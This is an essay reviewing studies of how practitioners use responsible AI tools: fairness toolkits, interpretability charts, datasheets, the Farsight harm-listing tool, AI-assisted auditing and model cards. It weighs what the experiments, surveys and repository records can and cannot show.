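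The dilemma applies more to some steps than others. Installing the toolkit in one minute instead of 20, or loading data without converting it, doesn't make anyone's decisions worse, but rushing the choice of metric and groups can. Toolmakers could therefore make the mechanical steps as fast as possible and slow developers down when they choose metrics and groups, although developers with an example notebook will always be tempted to skip the slow part. Warnings also can't catch every mistake. If a developer deletes the sex column before training, the toolkit never receives it and can't detect the problem.

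Longer use can be a good sign. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), practitioners who read "sticky stories" during a harm identification task spent much longer on it than those who read baseline stories, and thought of more kinds of harm. Scoring the stories on speed would have favored the baseline ones.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Developers can still misuse a tool after nearly all the onboarding is removed. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave data scientists interpretability tools that were already running and watched how they used them. These tools show how a model's inputs affect its predictions, usually in charts.

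The researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often ran into. They then built six such problems into an exercise using 1994 US census data and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless developer might do to fill in missing values. The model's predictions then had a conspicuous spike at age 38.

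Eleven data scientists from the company each received a printed tutorial and a notebook containing the data, a trained model and one of two tools. Six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input, so a chart can show each effect on its own. The other five used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The researchers asked questions that pointed toward each problem and gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

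| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Old data that may not suit the present | 10 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 |
| The same information in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 |
| One job category under several names | 1 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average. Most of these were in the top two rows, where the researchers asked directly whether a 1994 model would work today and how to use 20 of the model's errors to improve it. The other four problems were in the data's columns and values, and each participant found only one of them on average (11 of a possible 44 in total). Yet participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

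Several participants used the charts to explain away things that should have worried them. One looked at the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Others trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available, while two lost faith in a tool that didn't explain enough. Similarly, in 2022, a participant using Fairlearn felt uncomfortable because they couldn't see what the toolkit was doing to the data, then relaxed as soon as they saw its dashboard. A usability evaluator would probably count that as a success, though the participant might have understood no more than before.

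Kaur and colleagues followed up with a survey, keeping 197 responses from people with machine learning experience. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two tools and to either normal or manipulated charts. In the manipulated charts, they rearranged the input names so the least important inputs appeared most important.

People who saw the manipulated charts had less confidence in the model. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and their ratings of whether the model was ready to deploy did not differ significantly. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model above neutral. Depending on the type of chart, only 2% to 6% of participants could accurately describe what its score axis measured, and about half did not understand it at all.

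People using the additive model read the charts more accurately than people using SHAP and found the work less demanding. (The additive model's software comes from Microsoft, where all but one of the researchers worked.) People with more machine learning experience also read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Better design and more knowledge both seem to help, but being easy to start using doesn't guarantee that a tool is well designed or that its users are knowledgeable. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) later compared practitioners who had such tools with others who did not, to find out whether the tools themselves impair understanding.

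### Sessions from 2025 and 2026

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists, 11 novices and 12 experts, use SHAP to explore records of the Titanic's passengers in sessions that averaged 68 minutes. The novices tended to let the charts guide their exploration. The experts started with their own ideas and consulted SHAP selectively, which made them more critical but also more rigid.

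The novices then scored 81% on a ten-question test, against 74% for the experts. The gap is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Naqvi and colleagues think the novices did better because they inspected the charts more thoroughly and so remembered more details. If they are right, a quiz at the end of a session may measure close attention to the display more than good judgment about the model. "Expert" is also relative here, since nobody in the study was older than 30.

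About 400 people responded to the first call for participants with high scores on a test of AI literacy, but in interviews most knew less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded this round and recruited again through more trusted channels. That was sensible for a study of people's own skill, but it means the sessions don't show how developers use SHAP with an AI assistant, which is increasingly common.

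In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers rather than developers. Participants used FairAware, a dashboard that showed how a job-matching system treated different groups. They spent about 17 minutes of a roughly 70-minute online study on three tasks. Forty-two of the 70 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female".

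Only the time participants spent on the task predicted whether they succeeded; how well they understood the metrics did not. The dashboard displayed the scores so plainly that people could identify the worst-off group without knowing what the scores meant. Participants' own sense of how well they understood the metrics correlated only weakly with their score on a test of understanding (0.26), and more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51).

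The number of times people opened or hovered over an explanation did not correlate significantly with their understanding, perhaps because curious people and confused people click and hover in similar ways. Seven participants named a chart of possible causes as the most helpful feature, but only two of them used it for its intended task. Verheyden and colleagues advise treating the result of any single session as preliminary.

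Research has also begun to cover users in universities, as in *Inside Fairness Tools*, a poster presented at the VL/HCC conference on human-centric computing in October 2025. These users are a useful comparison because they often work with the same metrics and code but have no product to release.

### Habit, colleagues and deadlines

First-use sessions are good at revealing errors that people can't report. If seven of 11 practitioners remove sensitive features to try to make a model fair, the mistake is unlikely to be rare. The 11 were not a random sample, but if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for how common it is would start at about 31%. Sessions also expose small obstacles that toolmakers can fix with little work. For example, one participant in 2022 found the name of Fairlearn's `CorrelationRemover` easier to understand than AI Fairness 360's `DisparateImpactRemover`.

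One-hour sessions provide much less evidence about the tenth use of a tool than about the first. If one tool takes ten minutes to learn and 20 minutes to run on each release, while another takes three hours to learn and five minutes to run, any first session would favor the first tool. By the twelfth release, though, the first would have taken 250 minutes in total and the second 240. With a release every two weeks, that happens within six months. Understanding might also improve with practice. FairAware users' median score on the test of understanding rose from 39.6% to 43.2% in one sitting, and Verheyden's team expect further gains with more use. But with repeated use, a copied example could equally become a permanent part of the code that nobody questions.

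Participants also worked alone. Several participants in the 2022 study wanted to show their analysis to education experts, lawyers or the people who had built the dataset, and 21 of 27 survey respondents said they would involve legal and regulatory experts in a fairness issue. A colleague might have quickly spotted the missing column, or might have approved of removing it, since most of the participants thought that was a good idea. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues called for research on teams and for long-term ethnographic studies, in which researchers observe a workplace over months. Deng and colleagues were still asking for more long-term and ethnographic research in their 2026 review.

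A session's time limit is a poor substitute for a deadline. Someone with 30 minutes left in a paid study can rush through the toolkit but can't really decide to skip it, as a developer with a release due on Friday could, because using it is the whole task. Whether that developer opens it may depend on who is asking for the results, and in the sessions the researchers were asking. Of the 24 survey respondents who answered a question about what influences their decision to test for fairness, 22 said that stakeholder demand was important.

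## Comparative experiments: whether using a tool changes the work

Watching people use a tool cannot show what they would have done without it. A developer who spots a skewed dataset after opening a toolkit might have spotted it anyway. Researchers therefore need to compare either the same people before and after they get the tool (a within-subjects design) or similar people with and without it (a between-subjects design). Four such experiments, run between 2020 and 2026, had 166 participants in total. In each, people worked for a couple of hours at most on a task the researchers set.

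### Before and after a toolkit tutorial

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, combined the two designs in a study of 30 machine learning practitioners. Eleven had used Fairlearn, nine had used AI Fairness 360, and ten had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness. The 20 who had used a toolkit did one task in about an hour, with their usual toolkit available. The ten newcomers spent about two hours doing the same task without a toolkit, following a tutorial on one of the two toolkits, and then doing a second task with it.

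In the first task, a hospital wanted to predict which patients would return within 30 days. In the second, an insurer wanted to predict who would use a lot of medical care, so it could set prices. The researchers planted problems in both datasets. They made a patient's region a close proxy for race in the hospital data. In the insurer's data, they removed body weights mostly from women's records, so a developer who dropped incomplete rows, a routine cleaning step, would also drop many women. The tasks also raised questions about possible harms that had little to do with the model's accuracy, such as whether an insurer should price people this way at all.

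The newcomers did not think about fairness on their own in the first task. After the tutorial, they discussed unfair outputs, weighed metrics against each other and suggested ways to reduce the gaps. One said, "If it's quick and easy, run a quick check", and could imagine such a check finding something unexpected. This is decent evidence for making toolkits easy to start using. But Balayn and colleagues saw no effect in either direction on how people thought about harms beyond unfair outcomes, such as the model's purpose or the pay of data labelers.

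The toolkits also narrowed some people's work. Twelve of the 30 ran every available fairness metric without considering what each one meant, then accepted a model once a few metrics, often chosen arbitrarily, reached some value. In the earlier hiring example, such a developer would print gaps of 15, 0 and 4 points and have no grounds for preferring one. The twelve included six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with some fairness experience, and two of the 11 with the most. These groups are small, and if experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the newcomers and the most experienced group would still occur about 8% of the time.

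Running every metric can be a sensible way to work if the developer then chooses among them. In their supplementary material, Balayn and colleagues list 11 people who chose all the available metrics, and four of them also appear on the lists of people who gave reasons for prioritizing particular metrics, such as the relative severity of different errors. A log of the developer's code would not show whether the developer had made such a choice or had run everything carelessly, so the researchers needed the spoken explanations to tell.

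How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than which toolkit they used. All ten practitioners who had learned through contact with researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged metrics by the use case. Half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at every metric without reflecting on it. Nobody assigned people to these backgrounds, though, and careful people may be more likely to seek out such contact.

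For a similar reason, the newcomers' improvement can't all be attributed to the toolkit. The tutorial explained fairness as well as the software, and an interviewer kept asking participants why they were doing things. No group did both tasks without a tutorial. One newcomer said the whole discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had. Adding a group that discussed fairness for an hour without using the software would have shown how much the toolkit added.

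### A datasheet beside unfamiliar data

In her doctoral research, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 machine learning engineers to consider a request from a jewelry chain that wanted to detect faces in its stores, then recognize repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". All of them received 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had selected so that about 89% appeared to show white people and 71% appeared to show men. She randomly gave 11 of the engineers a datasheet as well, which acknowledged the skew and stated that the people in the photographs had not necessarily consented to their publication.

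The engineers worked on their own computers, thinking aloud for about 25 minutes as they planned what to do. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about the plan and only later asking directly about ethical or legal issues. She recorded when each engineer first raised an ethical issue.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet (11) | Without datasheet (12) |
|---|---|---|
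| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Of the engineers with a datasheet, 64% raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of those without. With so few people, a gap at least this large would appear about 22% of the time even if datasheets had no effect. The result is promising but needs a bigger study. The recordings make it more convincing, because four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet. Two of them did so when they reached the passage about consent, which contained information they could not have learned from the photographs.

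Ten of the 11 engineers who had the datasheet opened it without encouragement, although Boyd had worried that busy engineers would ignore it. Three remarked on its length and went to look at something else, then came back when they had questions about the data. The engineer who never opened it was the only person in either group who never mentioned an ethical issue.

One engineer joked through much of a datasheet that its contents were somebody else's problem. But on reaching a question about whether anyone had analyzed the effect on the people in the photographs, the engineer said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". Boyd suggests that people who write datasheets consider shortening them or highlighting the important parts. A shorter datasheet would fit more easily into a working day, but whoever shortened it would have to guess which question would prompt this reaction.

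Four engineers considered finding a different dataset, and all four had the datasheet. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing a changed decision. But Boyd could have counted many other things, so this result deserves less weight than an outcome chosen in advance.

There are other reasons to be cautious about Boyd's results. She coded the recordings herself and could see whether a datasheet was on the screen. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were already on many people's minds. Everyone without a datasheet named an issue by the end of the interview, so a colleague who asks "do you see any ethical problems here?" might achieve much of the same effect in a few seconds, although the question wouldn't supply facts about consent as a datasheet can.

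The 25 minutes also exclude compiling the datasheet, which probably takes the most work. Boyd had filled it in, so the engineers only had to read it.

### Warnings inside the prompt editor

Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is a more direct attempt to fit a responsible AI tool into people's existing work. It is for people who create applications by writing prompts for a large language model, and it runs inside the editor where they write them. An alert symbol signals possible risks, and a sidebar shows news reports of related AI incidents, along with potential uses and harms generated by AI. The full version adds an interactive tree of uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit and extend. Farsight Lite offers much less, with only one directly affected group for each use.

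A tool like this was clearly needed. Six of the ten people who helped with its early design had no expertise in responsible AI, and none of those six usually thought about harms while writing prompts.

Wang and colleagues then tested Farsight with 42 people recruited at Google. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summarizer without help. They then had up to 25 minutes to consider a classifier of toxic text with one of three tools, and this time included a short tutorial and a small prompt-writing exercise. Finally, they had another ten minutes to list harms from an article summarizer, again without help. Fourteen people used Farsight, 14 used Farsight Lite, and 14 used a guide in an ordinary online document that combined Microsoft's harm-modeling exercise with a list of 20 types of harm.

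People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on the last task than on the first, those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.0 more, and those who had used the guide listed 0.1 fewer. This is better evidence than the before-and-after comparison of newcomers to fairness toolkits, because people were randomly assigned to the three groups and all three had the same practice and the same interviewers. The researchers tested whether each group's change differed from zero rather than whether the groups differed from each other, but the differences are large for a ten-minute task.

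In 28 of the sessions, participants also tried a second tool on a fourth task, a math tutor. Participants ended up with about four more harms listed with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This result is less impressive because the software wrote many of those harms and participants only had to select those they agreed with.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of putting a tool inside the editor. The Farsight groups got examples written for their particular prompt in the editor, while the guide group got general questions in a separate document. Either difference could explain the result. Another group with Farsight's AI-generated examples pasted into the same kind of document would have separated the two effects.

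The experiment also didn't test the main argument for an alert inside the editor, which is that it might reach people who weren't thinking about harm, because everyone in the study was told to look for as many harms as possible. The results don't show whether someone rushing to finish a prompt would click on the symbol, or learn to ignore it after a week.

Finding more harms is useful only if they are worth knowing about. Seven raters, four of them co-authors, scored 989 harms for likelihood and severity, three raters per harm, without knowing which tool each harm came from. Average scores did not change significantly, which Wang and colleagues took to mean that quality stayed the same. But the raters barely agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Ratings this noisy could easily hide a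 moderate drop in quality.

In the recordings, most participants started from technical failures, such as a wrong summary, before using a tool. Afterwards, more of them started from who would use the product and for what. This shift occurred in all three groups, including the one using the unpopular guide, and was strongest with Farsight. The guide did not lengthen participants' lists of harms, however. Three people listed fewer harms after using it, and the researchers suspect that it had tired them out.

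Participants found both versions of Farsight easier to use than the guide. They liked the news reports less than its other features, partly because the articles took time to read and sometimes seemed irrelevant. A toolmaker who followed these ratings might remove the only part of the sidebar that describes real events. Every tool had the same time limits, so the study can't show whether Farsight saves time.

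### AI assistance for auditors

Farsight's AI suggests what could go wrong, and the user still has to decide which suggestions to keep. A September 2026 study tested what happens when AI also takes over some of the judging and writing.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 students on one university course to find failures in an AI shopping assistant. Most had never done this kind of testing. Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it, and about half started with each condition. In the assisted condition, one AI agent suggested messages that might provoke a failure, a second read the finished conversation and flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report.

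| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 248 | 310 |
| Successful attempts | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Different attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of failure per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median report length | 16 words | 52 words |

The students made 25% more attempts with help, and more than four times as many attempts succeeded. Thirty students had a higher success rate with help, six had a lower one, and 35 found nothing in either condition.

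The students decided what counted as a success, and in the assisted condition they did so after seeing an agent's opinion. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the higher rate may partly reflect a change in how students judged the shopping assistant's replies. Messages that students wrote without the agent's suggestions also succeeded more often in the assisted condition (12.9%, against 4.4% in the unassisted one). Students may have picked up ideas from the suggestions, or the flags may have made them more willing to call a reply a failure. Experts could have settled this by rating the conversations without knowing the condition.

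The agent's suggestions helped students get started. Twenty-four said the suggestions led them to attacks they might not have imagined, which they would otherwise have needed reading or practice to learn. Six said the suggestions also anchored them, so that their own messages began to resemble the agent's. The class as a whole covered every attack strategy both with and without AI help, but AI help led more students to try each one.

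The clearest drawback was in the reports. Students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The AI-drafted reports were three times as long as the students' own, so a manager who judged documentation by length would have rated them higher.

Students also recorded the same type of failure as the flagging agent for 96% of the attempts it flagged. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people often went along with the agent's assessment, but the figures are hard to interpret. The agent flagged 275 of the 310 attempts, while students counted only 51 as successes, so at least 224 of the flagged attempts had not worked in the students' view. Students seem to have kept the agent's failure type for these attempts without agreeing that they had worked. They had also chosen which types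 of failure to aim for in advance, which could explain some of the agreement.

Those 224 flags would also take up a reviewer's time, since there are more than five flags to read for every success. At a minute each, reading all 275 flags would take over four and a half hours, far longer than the students had.

In the second part of the research, four practitioners from e-commerce each spent about an hour trying the system and reviewing the students' results on a dashboard. One looked first at the most common type of failure and another at the most severe, while a third would have escalated privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. The practitioners wanted to know what the students had tested, and to replay a successful attack after a fix to see whether it still worked.

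They also wanted to check the AI agents. They asked when the attack strategies had last been updated, and one worried that generated attacks would become too similar. Another said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents", meaning the agents that attack a system to find its weaknesses. Four people are too few to show how common these concerns are, but the concerns identify work that a 12-minute session leaves out. Someone has to maintain the auditing agents and find out whether a change in the results comes from the product or from the agents.

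### Learning time when an AI agent writes the code

Many design requirements for responsible AI tools are based on the assumption that learning the software takes a lot of time. Some practitioners in the toolkit experiment agreed. One said a company could not have a new employee spend a week or two learning a fairness toolkit, and another complained about the data structure that AI Fairness 360 requires. Developers who use a coding agent have much less to learn, so a toolkit's resemblance to scikit-learn matters much less to them.

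None of the four experiments compared developers who integrated a toolkit by hand with developers who used a coding agent. But to save time, Balayn and colleagues let participants describe an analysis instead of coding it themselves, and then gave them prepared code for it, which is much like using a coding agent. Even without having to write the code, 12 of the 30 participants used the metrics without considering what they meant.

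An agent could make some mistakes harder to see. Here is an example with invented figures, similar to the missing body weights in the insurer's data. Suppose 1,000 women in the test data go on to need a lot of medical care, and 300 of them have no recorded weight. The model misses 70 of the 700 women with complete records. If someone fills in the missing weights, it also misses 120 of the other 300, so its real miss rate for women is 19%. An agent that drops incomplete rows before the test would report 10%. If the rate for men is also 10%, the test would show no gap between women and men.

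The call to the fairness metric would be correct and the code would run without errors. To find the problem, a reviewer would have to read the cleaning step and ask why so many women's weights were missing. Developers who wrote that step would at least have seen the row count fall. Those who received finished code might never look, especially if the result was favorable.

AI-written documentation poses a similar risk. In Boyd's experiment, one engineer was somewhat reassured just because a datasheet existed, since it suggested that someone had already discussed the concerns about the data. That inference is reasonable when a person has spent days on the answers, but not when an agent has filled in the template from a file name and a web page and nobody has edited the draft.

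For a developer with a capable coding agent, then, learning the interface is probably no longer the slowest part of a fairness check. Reviewing the code and interpreting the result are likely to take longer. It is uncertain how much longer, because Park and colleagues did not report how long students spent checking the agents' work, and the other three experiments had no agents' work to check. A useful experiment would give all its participants a coding agent, plant an error like the dropped rows, and record how long each person spent on review and whether they found the error. Timing only the first successful run would leave out review time and missed errors, making the agent look almost entirely beneficial.

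### From a set task to a real project

These experiments provide reasonable evidence that the tools work on a set task. At least with Farsight, people can find more problems when they have the tool open, some time to use it and a reason to look. There is weaker evidence that datasheets and toolkits have the same effect. Each study measured an outcome within the session, such as a spoken concern, a list of harms or a report.

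A real project adds several steps, and each can shrink the effect. In Boyd's experiment, the share of engineers who raised a problem unprompted was 30 percentage points higher with the datasheet. Suppose the true effect is that large, but only half of engineers at work open the datasheet. Suppose also that half of those who notice a problem because of it tell a manager, and a third of those managers change the project. The datasheet would then change about 2.5% of projects. The last three rates are invented, and a company could raise any of them without changing the datasheet. Such a small effect might still be worthwhile if the projects were important, but an experiment with 23 people could not detect it.

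The effects might also fade. Farsight users listed more harms a few minutes after they had used the tool, when its categories were fresh in their minds. Wang and colleagues could have tested whether the effect lasted, with little extra work, by sending the same people another application to consider a month later. Repeated use could instead strengthen the habit of looking for harms, or it could teach people to dismiss the alert. Trials in working teams could track either change over several releases.

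Short tasks also let participants choose extra caution without facing its consequences. An engineer who wants a new dataset in a 25-minute exercise does not have to pay for it or explain the delay. After seeing the list of harms, one Farsight participant said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth building, but the feature existed only for the study.

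## Adoption surveys and public records: which tools are taken up and kept up

A tool can do well in an experiment and still go unused at work, where nobody assigns it. To find out which tools people choose, researchers have surveyed practitioners and examined public records, mainly code repositories and model cards.

### A survey based on a standard model of adoption

Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 software practitioners about fairness toolkits. They recruited through Prolific, an online research-participant platform, and prioritized people who already knew a lot about fairness and its toolkits. A quarter of the respondents were software developers or programmers, 15% were project managers, and 14% were data analysts, data engineers or data scientists.

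The questions followed the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, which researchers have applied to many kinds of technology. In the version Voria and colleagues used, six factors may affect a person's intention to use a tool:

- expected performance, the belief that the tool will help them do their job better
- expected effort, or how easy the tool seems to use (a high score means easy)
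- social influence, the belief that people who matter to them think they should use it
- enjoyment
- organizational support, the belief that their organization has the resources and technical setup for using it
- habit, or how far they use it automatically

Voria and colleagues dropped a seventh factor, price, because most fairness toolkits are free. Respondents rated statements about each factor on a seven-point scale and answered one question about how often they used a toolkit. In the model, actual use depends on intention, habit and organizational support.

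A path coefficient measures how strongly one part of the model is associated with another when the other factors are held constant. The coefficient from expected performance to intention is 0.465. So if two respondents differ by one standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary between people) in expected performance but match on everything else, the model predicts that their intentions will differ by 0.465 standard deviations.

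| Factor | Path to intention | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | 0.465 | below 0.001 |
| Habit | 0.323 | below 0.001 |
| Organizational support | 0.090 | 0.242 |
| Expected effort | 0.056 | 0.531 |
| Social influence | 0.011 | 0.862 |
| Enjoyment | −0.067 | 0.94 as printed |

Together, the six factors account for 63% of the variation in intention. Habit had the strongest path to actual use, reported as 0.543, followed by intention at 0.161. Organizational support had no significant link to use either, which conflicts with what practitioners tend to say in interviews.

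Two numbers in the table published by Voria and colleagues don't fit the numbers beside them. The table puts the path from habit to use at 0.543, but the average estimate across 10,000 random resamples of the data, which should be close to that figure, is 0.455. Multiplying the printed t statistic by the standard deviation also gives about 0.45, so the correct estimate may be 0.453, with two digits swapped in the table. For enjoyment, a t statistic of 0.852 implies a p-value of about 0.39, so the printed 0.94 is probably missing a digit. Neither correction changes which results are significant.

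### What the effort result can and cannot tell toolmakers

Once the model accounted for the other factors, respondents who found toolkits easy to use were barely keener to use them, which suggests that ease of use does little to drive adoption. This fits poorly with the usual design requirements and with the earlier survey, in which just over half of the respondents said they would look for the fastest solution. Voria and colleagues suggest that technically skilled people care more about what a toolkit does than how hard it is to learn. They still recommend improving usability, although their result does little to support this.

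The result is weaker evidence against an effect of ease of use than it looks, because the standard 95% confidence interval for the effort path runs from about −0.12 to 0.23. An effect at the top of that range would be half the size of the effect of expected performance.

Ratings of ease and usefulness also overlap. Voria and colleagues report that a measure of this overlap slightly exceeded 3 for both expected effort and expected performance, but they contradict this by giving 2.47 as the highest value in the model. At a value of 3, the other factors predict two-thirds of the variation in a rating, so its own contribution is hard to separate. Ease may also affect developers' intention to use a toolkit by changing how useful they think it is. A developer who can't get a toolkit to run will get no results and may well rate it as useless. In the model, that developer's low intention to use it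 would appear as an effect of expected performance, even though the cause was a difficult installation.

Choosing respondents for their familiarity with toolkits adds to the problem. Practitioners who gave up during installation are less likely to be in the sample, and those who remain may all find the software easy enough to use. A survey of people who had just tried a toolkit for the first time might have found a much stronger effect.

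Respondents also reported their habits, intentions and use in the same questionnaire, and nobody checked the answers against their work. Someone who runs Fairlearn every week will report both a habit and frequent use, so the strong path between the two is little evidence of how a habit begins. Ease of use could matter most in the first week and hardly at all a year later, but finding out would require surveying the same people several times.

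The result for expected performance is more reliable, but its meaning is uncertain. Voria and colleagues define this factor in terms of doing one's job better, yet they take the result to mean that practitioners want toolkits that reduce bias well. A developer who expects a toolkit to produce a chart that satisfies a manager could score as high as one who expects it to make a hiring model fairer.

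### Which fairness tools last

Repositories record every change to a tool's code, so they can be used to check what people say. For *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, for fairness tools, using keywords from a set of known ones. They then used a classifier trained on 1,003 repositories from earlier research to sort the projects by their activity over the previous 24 months. In that earlier research, "active" meant at least one change to the code in the past six months.

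Of the projects, 32.2% were active and 62.7% were inactive, and the owners of the remaining 5.1% had made them read-only. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) reports that 20 of 62 projects were actively maintained. The two papers give the total as 50, 61 or 62 in different places, so we can only say that about a third were active.

According to Mim and colleagues, 53% of the projects became inactive within three years. Many of the active ones were only one to three years old, so some of them will probably become inactive too.

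On average, active projects had about 14 more contributors than inactive ones and about 195 more merged changes (proposed changes that the maintainers accepted). This comparison is partly circular, because the classifier used both numbers to decide which projects were active. A few large projects also raise the averages. For example, Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox merged 637 changes in 2022 alone.

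Differences in maintenance by project origin are more informative because the classifier didn't use origin. About 43% of the projects came from industry, 40% from universities and 17% from individuals, and those from industry were maintained most consistently. One plausible reason is that a company with customers has a reason to keep paying a maintainer, while a university group can move on after publishing its paper. Owners of inactive projects had also made about 20 more changes on average than owners of active ones. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it is what one would expect if many of the inactive projects depended on one person who eventually stopped.

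A tool may still work even if no one is updating it. Deon adds an ethics checklist to a data science project, and the questions in that checklist could still be useful after years without an update. A library that computes metrics is more likely to break because it relies on other libraries that keep changing.

### What abandonment costs a team

Mim and colleagues counted 285 mentions of library updates in the projects' records and 129 of deprecation, the phasing out of old features. Oracle's Guardian AI, for example, had to move to newer versions of scikit-learn and SciPy. When the maintainers leave, anyone still using the tool has to do this work.

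Suppose the company in the earlier hiring example runs a fairness check on every release, using a toolkit whose maintainers have left. A new version of scikit-learn then breaks the check. The team can stay on the old version and miss later security fixes, repair the toolkit and maintain it themselves, or switch to another toolkit, which means learning a new interface and rewriting the check.

Replacing a tool can also make new results impossible to compare with past ones. In the hiring example, Fairlearn's result for equalized odds was 0.043, the larger of two gaps. The other gap was zero, so a replacement that averaged the two would give 0.021, and a manager comparing releases might think the model had become fairer. For a team with a deadline that week, deleting the check is the quickest option.

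Close integration makes this loss bigger, because there is more code to rewrite. If replacing a toolkit takes five working days (an invented figure) and there is a 53% chance of having to do it within three years, the expected loss is about 2.7 days, far more than the hour or two of learning that a usability study would measure. The risk is surely lower for Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, which have both attracted steady interest since 2019. A coding agent could also do much of the repair, leaving mainly the checking. Even so, a team choosing between toolkits would benefit from looking at who maintains each one before comparing tutorials.

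### Which parts of a model card people fill in

Completed documentation templates are themselves a public record. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, shows a model card on each model's page if the developer has written one. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analyzed all 32,111 cards that were on the site in October 2022. Only 43% of models had a card, but those models received 90.5% of the downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect whether each card had certain sections.

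| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even the 2% figure for environmental impact overstates how often developers write this section themselves. Model-building software apparently wrote 542 of those 639 sections automatically, which leaves 97 that people may have written, or 0.3% of all cards.

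Later studies found similar gaps. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, using a program that gathers information from a model's page into a machine-readable inventory. The program found datasets for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 16.7% and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%. The figure for limitations is close to the 2022 figure, but the samples and methods differ too much to show that nothing changed.

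The program also found no statement of intended use for any of the models, which is hard to believe. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports an intended use section in more than half of 378 sampled cards, although 31% of those sections were empty. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the program extracted information may have affected which fields appeared.

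Reading cards by hand avoids this problem. In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four people checked 39 items on the cards of the 500 most downloaded sentiment classification models. They found nothing about bias, risks or limitations for 96% of the models, and nothing about training data for 68%. But the top 100 models accounted for over 99.99% of all downloads, so the 96% figure mostly reflects models that hardly anyone uses and is weak evidence about the cards people rely on.

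The choice of sample and definitions can greatly change the results. Over 90% of the 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) included evaluation metrics, whereas only 15.4% of Liang's cards had an evaluation section. About 20% of the Atlas cards covered interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. Across the studies, model cards describe how a model was built more often than its limits and risks, but no single percentage applies to model cards in general.

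### Lack of time, knowledge or reward

Readers can't tell from an empty model card field why the developer left it blank. The usual explanation is that developers are too busy, which would suggest a shorter or quicker template. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes and was about 600 words long. Forty minutes is short compared with the work of building most models, though it doesn't include any new tests of bias or performance.

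Writing time also can't easily explain which sections people skip. Among the 1,000 most downloaded models, 71% of the cards had a completed training section, but only 22% had a completed limitations section. The two probably take about as long to type, since completed training sections averaged 168 words and completed limitations sections averaged 151.

Lack of knowledge explains this difference better. Developers know how they trained a model because they chose the settings. To describe its limitations, they have to look for failures, and may need data they don't have about groups of people. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) provides some indirect support. It reports that considerably more sections came out empty when researchers withheld a model's research paper from the AI system writing its card. So some gaps may exist because the information is missing from the repository,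 or because nobody produced it.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers of generative AI models about their documentation for *Navigating Uncertainties*. One developer tested for bias with a well-known benchmark because it was easy to run and others had used it, but did not report how often the model made things up. Another considered toxicity and bias "way too hard" to document. Tang and colleagues point out that researchers have ways to measure both across cultures, so part of the problem is that developers don't know these methods or don't trust them.

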